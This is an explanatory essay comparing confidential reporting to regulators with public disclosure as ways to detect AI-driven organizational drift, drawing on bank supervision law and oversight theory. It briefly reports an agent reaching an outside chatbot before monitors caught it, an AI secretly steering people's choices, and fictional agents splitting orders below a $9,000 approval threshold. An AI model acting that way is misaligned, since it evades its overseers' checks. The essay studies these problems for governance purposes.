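# Confidential reporting to regulators versus public disclosure of sensitive AI information

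## Two audiences for sensitive information, and what drift means

Governments have two ways to make a company share what it knows about the risks it creates. Confidential reporting is a duty to give information to a public authority that must keep it from the public. Public disclosure is a duty to publish the information. Some industries have both duties. A large American bank, for example, publishes its accounts every quarter and also opens its loan files to government examiners, who must keep what they find confidential.

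Confidential reports go to a small number of examiners and agency staff, who usually know the industry and can often demand answers to follow-up questions. Public disclosure reaches everyone else. Journalists want a story, researchers want figures they can compare across firms, and investors want to know what the shares are worth. Rivals read it closely, and so do customers and third parties the company has harmed, some of whom may learn from it that the company was the cause. Few of these readers can compel the company to tell them more, but they are numerous and nobody can order them to keep quiet.

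Artificial intelligence (AI) policy has recently begun to include both channels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. It recommended a system for reporting harms after a model's release, protection for whistleblowers, and rules requiring developers to publish information. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of it by law.

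### What drift looks like in a firm

Much of the debate about AI disclosure concerns sudden events, such as a break-in or a dangerous new capability. Drift, by contrast, is the gradual departure of an organization's conduct from the wishes of the people who are supposed to direct it. The drift considered here happens because AI systems do more and more of the organization's work and decision-making. Detection happens when someone outside the organization recognizes the drift and is in a position to act or raise the alarm. A supplier who notices odd orders but dismisses them has not detected drift, and neither has an official who has the right file but has not read it.

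Larkfield, an invented firm, sells payroll software. Its written policies require a manager to approve every purchase above $10,000 and an engineer to read every code change before release. In January, Larkfield hands its purchasing to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, such as collecting quotes and placing an order. A manager still approves the large orders. By spring, agents also write most of the code. The engineers cannot keep up with the volume, so a second agent summarizes each change, and they read the summaries instead of the changes themselves.

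Over the summer the purchasing agents, instructed to keep costs and delays down, begin routinely placing $9,000 orders, which need no signature. Nobody told them to, and no order breaks a rule. They also start to favor suppliers whose ordering systems answer in seconds, and an old supplier whom the founders had promised to stay with loses the account. By December the policy document has not changed, but agents approve one another's work under a permission that a busy head of engineering granted for one week in October and never withdrew.

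The founders would object to this if someone laid it out for them, but no one has, because no single step was large enough to call a meeting about. If they had looked at the December arrangement and chosen it, Larkfield would simply be a firm with fewer people, doing what its directors want. Delegation alone is not drift, though the two can look much the same from outside.

Four signs could help an outsider tell that something had changed at Larkfield.

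| Sign | What an outsider would count | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work led by AI | Tasks that agents carry from request to result | Nearly all purchasing and code review by December |
| Human sign-offs dropped | Decisions reserved for people that went ahead without a person's own judgment | Every code release since October, and many before it |
| Out-of-bounds actions per quarter | Actions beyond an agent's written limits | Few, since a $9,000 order is within the limit |
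| Conduct that departs from published policy | Gaps between what the firm promises and what it does | Releases that no engineer has read |

Only the last of these leaves traces that customers or suppliers might notice. The other three are recorded in Larkfield's own logs. The third is also a poor guide on its own, because Larkfield's violation count stays low all year while the firm drifts.

The second sign is the hardest to measure, since people can keep signing approvals after they have stopped judging what they approve. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research and development (R&D). One is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, but they warn that the list may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions easily or approve without looking. In *Handoff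 at Frontier AI Companies*, a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest a test in which the company plants flawed proposals among those its agents send up for approval and counts how many the human approvers override. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Approvers may well score poorly. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people picked the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor.

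They also distrust averages, because a company could truthfully report that people take part in most of its work even if agents do everything in one line of research. They therefore want companies to report by type of task and flag any line of work that agents lead from start to finish.

### Accidents, misconduct and drift

An accident happens at a particular time, so an investigator can put it on a timeline and look for its cause. In one case that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Larkfield has no equivalent event. An accident rate that climbs quarter after quarter may be a symptom of drift, but a firm can have a bad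 accident without drifting, and it can also drift for a long time before any accident happens.

Misconduct involves someone who knows about the wrongdoing, such as a manager who falsifies safety records, and a colleague may find out and report it. When a firm drifts, there may be nobody who knows that anything is wrong. This limits any reporting duty, confidential or public, because a company can report only what it has noticed or measured. Drift can become misconduct, though. If Larkfield's head of engineering discovers in January that the October permission is still open and keeps silent to avoid embarrassment, that silence is misconduct, and a colleague could uncover it.

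### Evidence that firms can drift from human direction

The real companies most like Larkfield are those that build AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues call this process handoff, and they divide it into the handoff of work, of review and of decisions. The handoff of work has gone furthest. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and it "led" 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Here "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved the work.

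Review is also being delegated to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the total, or at most one in a million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. Decisions have been delegated least, as people still set the overall direction of research and make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. The published numbers establish delegation on a very large scale but not drift, since Anthropic's leaders chose this course and the company publishes the numbers itself.

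*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why delegation might turn into drift. It considers whole societies, and argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human labor, which gives the people who work in them influence. If AI replaces that labor, the second kind of influence disappears and the first weakens as a result. Competition adds to the problem, since a firm that keeps strict human oversight is slower than one that does not. On this account, a society can move away from human interests even if no AI system rebels and each one does exactly what its local instructions require.

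At Larkfield, the missing worker is a purchasing clerk who would have complained informally to a founder about dropping the old supplier. Nobody ever recorded such complaints as a control.

Kulveit and colleagues connect the idea to earlier work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that machine learning would make society better at getting whatever it can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate to move faster, come to prefer dealing with other automated companies, and end up in a closed "production web" with no incentive to protect human well-being. Larkfield's supplier preferences are a very small example of this. Others have argued that corporations pursued returns at the expense of human welfare well before AI agents existed, which is a good reason not to blame AI for every case.

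*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. This is a serious objection to a forecast about civilization, but it has much less force against the modest claim that one firm can drift, because drift at Larkfield requires no better AI than companies already use.

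More has been written about how reviewers themselves wear down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Reviewers who face more output than they can read begin to trust it, tire of approval requests, and may in time lose the skill to judge the work. This can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that connects earlier research on automation to AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further and argue that extended use of AI degrades the abilities that oversight needs.

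Chan and colleagues take a more balanced view of automation's effect. They focus on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen that gap for all the reasons above. It can also narrow it, because a company can watch an agent continuously in a way that few employees would tolerate. Agents also leave far more complete logs than people do, though whether Larkfield's logs help anyone depends on who gets to read them.

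### Why firms ask for secrecy

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as the mix of data and settings a developer used to train its best model. Owners usually guard trade secrets from rivals. When the research organization METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

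Security is another reason for confidentiality, since an intruder could use a list of what agents may do unsupervised to choose which one to hijack. Firms also fear panic, because news that an AI system tried to sabotage its maker's work could drive away customers, and they fear lawsuits, in which an admission becomes evidence against them. These are respectable reasons for telling a regulator but not the public. Fear of government intervention, which Chan and colleagues mention as a reason a company might understate how much it has automated, is also a motive for withholding information from the regulator.

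The information that firms most want to protect is often the same information that would reveal drift. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of each of their measures, and they rate scores on public benchmarks low. They rate AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, which was close to the central problem at Larkfield, high, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work moderate to high. For both of these, they recommend that governments develop confidential reporting. Pistillo and colleagues would have companies report to the government, publish, or do both.

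Regulators may see more information about an organization that relies on AI, but more people can examine what is made public. Three existing arrangements offer evidence about which audience is more likely to notice that such an organization has drifted from human direction.

- In confidential bank supervision, the oldest of the three, American examiners inspect a bank from the inside and give it a secret score.
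- Under SB 53, a California law of September 2025, the largest AI developers send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own use of their models.
- Under disclosure laws, which include other parts of SB 53 and a New York statute, AI developers must publish documents on how they manage risk, for rivals and reporters alike to read.

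## How a report becomes a detection

Suppose a law obliged Larkfield to report on its use of AI agents. Six things would have to go right before an outsider understood that the firm had drifted. Somebody at Larkfield must notice, and what they notice must meet the law's threshold for a report. The firm must then report truthfully. Someone competent must read the report and see a pattern in it, and that reader must be able to act. Give each step a probability, on the condition that the steps before it succeeded, and the chance of detection is the product of all six:

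P(detection) = P(notice) × P(threshold) × P(candor) × P(read) × P(pattern) × P(act)

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, all six succeed about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Raising one step from 10% to 20% doubles the product, while raising another from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth, so improving the weakest step usually helps most. Nobody has reliable numbers for AI companies, but the formula is still useful for analyzing the effects of secrecy, which raises some of the six probabilities and lowers others.

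| Step | What it would take at Larkfield | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An engineer realizes that the October permission is still open | Little |
| Threshold | The open permission counts as reportable | Little, though firms may accept a lower threshold for private reports |
| Candor | The report describes the permission plainly | Helps |
| Read | Someone who understands AI agents opens the report | Harms, since few people may read it |
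| Pattern | The reader connects the permission with the $9,000 orders | Helps by allowing more detail, harms by leaving fewer people to look |
| Act | The reader can press the founders to change course | Harms, since nobody outside is pressing |

### Noticing, and the reporting threshold

Automated monitors miss many failures, even obvious ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were failures that somebody had a reason to complain about. The paper adds that established high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Near-miss reporting would suit Larkfield well, since a release that no engineer read and that happened to work is a near miss.

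The reporting threshold is an even bigger obstacle for drift, because laws mostly define reportable events by the harm they cause. The European Union's AI Act covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 also covers some deception by a model before any harm occurs, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Larkfield had no incident, and even actual incidents may not qualify. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misaligned AI agents, concludes that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the final answer to legal analysis.

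Publicity does not correct this bias toward dramatic events. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), public databases that collect AI incidents from the news over-represent sudden, striking events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

A law can avoid the threshold problem by requiring regular reports on ordinary operations, whether or not anything has happened, but the schedule matters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if developers report only when they release a model, they may leave out internal uses unconnected with any release, such as continuing research. A firm's internal practices could then drift for a year without appearing in its reports.

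### Why firms shade what they report

Secrecy ought to help most with candor, and economists who study banks have explained why. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that publishing what supervisors learn makes it harder for them to learn it. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explained the reasoning for general readers. Supervisors cannot see everything inside a bank, so they have to rely on what the bank gives them. A bank with bad news expects the supervisor to make demands, and if the supervisor will publish the news, the bank also expects investors to react. Healthy banks have little to fear from either, so the banks that withhold information are the troubled ones, where supervisors need it most.

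Publishing reports can give a troubled bank a reason to hide its problems. In an example with invented figures, reporting a problem honestly costs the bank $2 million in new demands from its supervisor. Hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $50 million penalty, for an expected cost of $5 million, so the bank does better to report. If the report is published, the market reaction costs the bank another $10 million. Honesty then costs $12 million, and the bank does better to hide the problem.

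Prescott and Slivinski explain why the law must also stop banks from publishing their own examination results. Banks with good ratings would publish them, and investors would grow suspicious of the banks that kept quiet. The best of those would then publish too, and so on until only the weakest stayed silent. This unraveling requires a report that the bank cannot fake, such as a supervisor's rating. An AI company could fake its own account of itself, so there is less reason to expect unraveling when AI companies report on themselves.

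In 2012, the economist Yaron Leitner reached a related result for an exchange that wants to know its members' trades. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) summarizes his finding that the exchange may do best to keep the trades secret so that members report them truthfully. In Leitner's model, secrecy worked only if members also faced a large enough risk that their trading partners would default.

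These economists do not oppose all publication. Prescott and Slivinski accept it for the 2009 stress tests, in which American regulators checked whether the largest banks could survive a severe shock, because the purpose was to reassure investors. But the Federal Reserve gave less detail two years later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks* (2014).

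Prescott's argument assumes that whatever the supervisor does about bad news also stays secret. Berlin dropped that assumption, since investors can see a bank cut its dividend or raise new capital. If a confession reliably leads to a visible order, then keeping the examination itself secret no longer protects the bank that confessed. The regulator has to make confession worthwhile in some other way, and in Berlin's model it sometimes lets the confessing bank off, which economists call forbearance. Banks tell the truth only if

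p_l ≥ (1 − m) × p_h

where p_l is the chance that a bank admitting weakness escapes the order, p_h is the same chance for a bank that claims to be strong, and m is the chance that the regulator's own checks expose a lie. Suppose every bank that claims to be strong escapes, so p_h is 1. If the checks work 80% of the time, the regulator must let off at least 20% of the banks that confess. If the checks work only 30% of the time, it must let off 70%, and there is not much point in hearing the truth if one has promised to ignore most of it. Berlin accordingly finds that publication wins when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate.

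That result ought to worry a new AI regulator. Its most likely interventions, such as delaying a product, would be visible to everyone, and for years it may be poor at checking a developer's claims.

Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt criticize Prescott's argument on different grounds in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024). They point out that he leaves out any benefit from outside readers. Where such benefits exist, they propose raising the penalties for untruthful reports and then publishing. In the invented example, a $130 million penalty raises the expected cost of concealment to $13 million, so honesty, at $12 million, is again cheaper, even with publication.

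Berlin doubts that regulators can credibly threaten very wasteful penalties. If they could, secrecy would always be the better policy in his model, because regulators could get banks to report honestly with almost no waste. But depositors in the model cannot investigate a bank, so it leaves out the benefit that Mehran and Spatt have in mind. Neither side's remedy addresses drift that the firm has failed to notice.

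Leniency toward reporters may encourage reporting more than threatening them or keeping reports from the public. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, acknowledges that fear of exposing intellectual property can cause under-reporting. It cites European aviation as a counterexample, where the law requires reports of safety events but protects the people who make them from punishment and has identifying details removed.

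Brookings' *Why Bank Regulators Should Make Their Secret Ratings Public* reports that supervision did not suffer when regulators began telling banks their own ratings. This is weak evidence about how much publication discourages candor, because a bank that learns its rating privately faces no market reaction.

### One examiner or a hundred outsiders

Even if secrecy does lead to full candor, having fewer readers is still a disadvantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one examiner with Larkfield's complete logs has a 50% chance of spotting the drift, while a hundred outsiders who read only what Larkfield publishes each have a 1% chance. The chance that all hundred miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 63%, which is higher than the examiner's.

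If Larkfield's lawyers redact the passages on approvals and each outsider's chance falls to 0.2%, the group's chance becomes 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. It would take 347 such readers to match the examiner. Much lighter redaction would also leave a hundred outsiders behind the examiner, because that happens once each one's chance drops below roughly 0.7%.

The 63% figure also depends on the outsiders being independent, so that one reader's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If all hundred rely on the same newspaper summary, their combined chance is 1%, the same as one reader's. If they form ten groups of ten, and each group repeats one member's reading, the chance is about 10%.

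Even outsiders who never speak to one another read the same document. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it contains any trace of the drift, and that a trace gives each reader a 2% chance of spotting it. Each reader still has a 1% chance overall, but a group of 100 has a chance of 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 43%. Adding readers could never raise that above 50%, because they cannot find what the firm left out.

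Publication may make readers less independent. Berlin describes a model by Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein in which investors trade less on their own information once a regulator discloses what it knows, so the regulator learns less from market prices. Similarly, if an agency published its verdict on each AI company, researchers might stop investigating for themselves, and the agency could learn less from them. Examiners are not fully independent of one another either, since two officials with the same training and the same file tend to miss the same things. Doubling the staff therefore does not double the chance of detecting a problem.

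### What a pooled total hides

A regulator can try to keep firms candid and still inform the public by publishing only totals, as California will do in its annual report on critical safety incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends a similar approach, with categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports, and accepts that protecting privacy this way means publishing less detail.

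Five hypothetical firms, each filing two incident reports a quarter on average, illustrate the problem. The actual count varies by chance. If reports occur independently at a steady average rate of λ per quarter, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k reports in a quarter is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. In one quarter, one firm files six reports and the other four file two each.

With λ = 2, a steady firm would file six or more reports only about 1.7% of the time, so an official who sees that firm's file has good reason to contact it. The public sees only a total of 14, against an expected 10. Chance alone produces a total of 14 or more in about 13.6% of quarters, or roughly once every two years, so it would probably get little press attention. With twenty firms, the total would be 44 against an expected 40, and chance produces that much or more about 28% of the time. Even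 a reader who grew suspicious would not know which firm to ask about.

The official's advantage is a little smaller than it looks, because watching five firms gives five chances of a false alarm. Even if all five are steady, at least one will reach six reports in about 8% of quarters. But drift tends to persist, and a steady firm would reach six or more reports in both of two given consecutive quarters only about one time in 3,600.

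Counts can also mislead someone who knows the firm's name. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often each use does harm. The firm with six reports may simply have tripled its use of agents or bought better monitors. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. If one fault produced all the extra reports, the events were not independent and the Poisson figures do not apply. An official can call the firm to ask about these possibilities, but someone who sees only a pooled total can't.

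### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists use the terms "police patrols" and "fire alarms" for the choice between one well-informed inspector and many scattered observers. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used them to explain how the US Congress controls government agencies that it seems barely to watch. Congress can patrol by examining an agency's work directly, or it can rely on alarms by giving affected people ways to complain and responding when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are more efficient, so a lack of patrols does not prove that Congress has given up control. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better in advance.

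A bank examination is a police patrol, while a disclosure law lets the public raise a fire alarm. Confidential reporting by the firm is harder to classify. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, count a signal from any informed party as a fire alarm, including one from the agency under oversight. By that definition, a company's confidential summary of its own risks is a fire alarm, and a regulator that only receives such summaries is not conducting a police patrol, even if it keeps them secret.

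Lupia and McCubbins also worked out when an overseer can learn anything from an alarm. Four conditions help:

- The person raising the alarm pays a penalty for lying.
- An informed party has taken some visible and costly action.
- The person raising the alarm probably wants what the overseer wants.
- Somebody may check the message.

Without any of the four, the overseer learns nothing. The expected penalty in the model is t × v, where t is the size of the penalty and v is the chance that someone verifies the message, so even a large fine has no effect when v is zero. A company reporting on itself often wants something different from what the regulator wants, and filling in a form takes little effort, so its report is informative mainly if someone may check it.

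Alarms from outsiders have their own weaknesses, the first being that someone has to notice a problem. The old supplier that Larkfield dropped knows only that it lost an account. Without a public document, neither the supplier nor anyone else has reason to connect the loss with software agents that favor quick replies.

People who do complain may be biased. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that the groups a regulation affects usually hold more extreme preferences than Congress or the agency, so their reports are not automatically credible. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe earlier work by Canice Prendergast on one-sided complaints. For example, students protest an unexpectedly low grade but not an unexpectedly high one. At Larkfield, the dropped supplier might complain, but the suppliers that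 the agents now prefer will not.

Having many readers also makes false alarms more likely. If each of a hundred outsiders independently has a 1% chance of seeing drift at a perfectly healthy firm, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Cameron and Gordon describe a model of the courts in which a higher court learns to ignore a judge who dissents too often. In their own analysis of elections, challengers can give voters very good information about the incumbent if voters can verify it with almost no effort. Redaction makes drift harder to spot, and it also leaves a reader who has correctly spotted it unable to prove it.

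One reply is to rely on competing sources of reports. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that competition among adversaries can discourage lying, because each has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. For AI companies, the obvious adversaries are rivals, journalists and safety researchers. How well this works depends on what they can observe. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that oversight by fire alarm makes regulation biased and inconsistent when the information reaching the overseer is coarse compared with the complexity of the subject. A press report about an AI company's internal approvals seems to fit that description.

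The case for alarms also assumes that patrols are expensive, as they are for Congress, which has a vast number of agency decisions to watch. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, so a government could afford to inspect each of them closely. It could not inspect every firm that merely uses AI, as Larkfield does, so the 1984 argument still mostly holds for those firms.

### Pressure to act, and the risk of capture

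A regulator that has spotted the drift still has to act on it. One worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Secrecy makes capture easier to hide because outsiders can't compare what the agency knew with what it did. Mehran and Spatt cite a 2019 study finding that regulators were nearly 44% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobby. That could reflect influence, or it could mean that banks with the money for lobbyists also have the money to avoid violations.

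Regulators can fail to act even when they aren't corrupt. Bank examiners told Mehran and Spatt that fear of being wrong leads them to delay decisions, sometimes for several quarters, even when a bank's condition is plainly poor. They expect management to challenge a lower rating, so they wait for more evidence. The Cato Institute blames pay in part, arguing that examiners before the 2008 financial crisis had too little incentive to act aggressively. An official who suspected drift at an AI company would be in a weaker position than these examiners, who can at least point to a bad loan.

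The usual remedy is to make the information public. Mehran and Spatt suggest in an earlier post, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), that outsiders with more information about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, might have raised alarms that regulators were missing. Prescott and Slivinski concede in a footnote that publication might force supervisors to act early. They add that a supervisor may then have reasons to slant its published findings, so someone would need to audit the supervisor after a failure.

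The same trade-off arises when outside evaluators work inside AI companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), if evaluators publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in but will face no public pressure to fix serious problems. Under an intermediate arrangement, the developer can block publication of the findings, but the public still learns that the review took place, when, and why.

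But publicity does not always have useful effects. Cameron and Gordon review models in which voters can see what a politician does but learn the results late or not at all. Politicians then have a reason to pander by taking popular steps they know will not work. The consequences of drift are slow to appear and hard to see, so an agency under public scrutiny might prefer a well-publicized fine for late paperwork to months of quiet argument about who approves what.

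The legal position of the report's reader also matters. An official who learns that Larkfield's agents approve one another's code may find that the firm has broken no rule, and the duty of confidentiality bars the official from telling Larkfield's customers.

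## How confidential bank supervision works

Bank examiners must also keep their findings confidential, but unlike an official who only receives a report from Larkfield, they can enter a bank, read its files and order it to change. Three federal agencies do most of this work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks. These three and a fourth agency, which supervises credit unions, grade more than 8,500 institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

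Nearly everything these agencies write about a particular bank is confidential supervisory information (CSI), a legal category that includes examination reports, ratings and related correspondence.

### One examination from start to finish

Wexcombe National Bank, a hypothetical bank with $20 billion in assets, lends mainly to small businesses. In January it starts using AI agents to assess loan applications. A loan officer must still approve each loan, but by autumn the officers approve most of them in under a minute, and few could explain why a given borrower qualified. Profits are up and no loan has gone bad. The directors, who promised shareholders careful lending by people who know their customers, are unaware of how the officers now approve loans.

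Examiners have to visit a bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. In September 2026, the agencies made more banks eligible for the 18-month schedule under an interim rule, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reported that nearly 200 banks may benefit. Larkfield's entire decline took less than a year, so an annual visit could miss most of it. The very largest banks have examiners on site all year.

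The examiners begin by telling Wexcombe what they want to see. Federal law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, lists cyber defense roadmaps, chief executive succession plans and merger proposals among the information banks must share. At Wexcombe, the examiners could ask for the agents' logs, pick fifty recent loans and have each officer explain the decision without looking at the agent's summary. No outsider could run that test, which checks directly for the sign of drift that is hardest to measure: officers approving loans without using their own judgment.

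The examiners then send the board of directors a report of examination, which describes the bank's condition and sets out their criticisms. Secrecy does little harm at this point because the directors, who have the most reason to object to what the loan officers are doing, read the report.

The examiners also grade the bank on six components, known by the acronym CAMELS: capital adequacy (the cushion that absorbs losses), asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the cash to pay depositors who want their money back) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1, the best, to 5, and give the bank a composite score on the same scale, based on their overall judgment rather than an average of the six. A poor composite raises the bank's deposit insurance premium, leads to an earlier next examination and can prevent a merger.

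Wexcombe might get a 3 for management, good scores for everything else and a composite of 2. Regulators have also been trying to narrow the management component. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, or FFIEC (2026), through which the agencies agree on common standards, proposed to link ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition. The law firm Debevoise, in *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), called this narrowing central to the plan. The final version, which the FFIEC announced on December 4, 2026, keeps the six components and the composite but focuses them on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The FFIEC can only recommend the new system, so each agency still has to adopt it. Michelle Bowman, who chairs the council, said that clearer factors would help examiners concentrate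 on material risks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) had anticipated the criticism that the proposal could make supervision less effective by playing down weak management.

### Findings that require correction

The examiners can also require Wexcombe to fix problems, usually by issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that the bank has to correct. A rule that the OCC and FDIC issued on August 27, 2026, and that took effect on November 2, limits when they may do this. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law. They may also issue one for conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, but only if it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to put the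 deposit insurance fund at material risk. For anything less, examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank can decline to act on and need not show to its board.

Wexcombe's officers have lost no money and broken no law. An examiner could argue that unread approvals will lead to bad loans. That argument might succeed, especially at a bigger or riskier bank, because the rule sets a lower threshold for material harm as a bank's risk grows. If the argument fails, the finding is reduced to an observation, and the directors may never hear of it.

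Some commenters made a similar argument against the rule, according to the summary the OCC (2026) and FDIC published with it. They said that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble and that the new standard would keep examiners from catching risks early. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. On the other side, one commenter asserted that a high percentage of findings were about non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands.

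The agencies may be right about solvency, but drift shows up in procedures long before it shows up in the accounts, if it ever does. A supervisor looking for drift would therefore need the kind of finding that the rule restricts. A legislature could avoid this problem by making human approval of certain decisions a legal duty, so that an examiner could cite a violation without having to predict a loss.

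The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The FDIC is also reviewing its older findings. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the agency will turn some into matters requiring attention (MRAs) and close the rest.

If Wexcombe fails to correct an MRA, the OCC can ask the bank's board to sign an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding, which stays private. For a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice", the OCC can then take formal action by issuing a cease-and-desist order or imposing daily fines, and the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive. In 1966, when Congress was creating the power to issue cease-and-desist orders, the head of another banking agency described an unsafe or unsound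 practice as imprudent conduct that could lead to abnormal risk. The August rule set a new definition, under which material harm must be likely or have already happened.

Final orders are public by law. An order that the bank has not yet signed is still confidential.

| Stage | What happens at Wexcombe | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The bank hands over loan files and the agents' logs | Nothing |
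| Report of examination | The board reads that officers approve loans without judging them | Nothing |
| CAMELS rating | The bank gets a 3 for management and a 2 overall | Nothing about Wexcombe |
| Observation or MRA | The examiners suggest or require a fix | Nothing |
| Informal agreement | The board promises to restore real review | Nothing |
| Formal order | The OCC orders the bank to restore it | The final order |

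The public can at least read more of the instructions examiners follow. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC released its manual on MRAs for the first time with the August rule.

### The rules behind the silence

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The eighth exemption covers anything contained in or related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution, if a regulator prepared or uses them. A regulator would therefore refuse a reporter's request for Wexcombe's report of examination. The fifth exemption protects privileged memos within and between agencies.

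Each agency adds its own regulation in Title 12 of the federal code: part 261 for the Federal Reserve, part 4 for the OCC and part 309 for the FDIC. Under the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, CSI remains the property of the Board no matter who holds it, and any part of a document that would reveal CSI is itself CSI. Outsiders who request CSI must show a substantial need for it that outweighs the need for confidentiality. A bank employee who receives a subpoena for CSI has to appear and "respectfully decline" to answer. If a court orders an answer anyway, the employee has to keep declining unless the order comes from a federal court that gave the Board a chance to object.

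Under the Federal Reserve's rule, and under a similar exclusion that the OCC proposed in August 2026, records that a bank makes for its own business are not confidential supervisory information (CSI) while the bank holds them, although the copies in the agency's files are. Wexcombe could therefore publish its agents' logs, but not the examiner's remark that nobody reads what the agents write.

In lawsuits, the agencies also rely on the bank examination privilege, which courts developed to protect frank exchanges between banks and their supervisors. It protects the agencies' opinions and recommendations more than plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. The privilege belongs to the agency, so Wexcombe could not waive it even if the report would help it defend itself against its shareholders.

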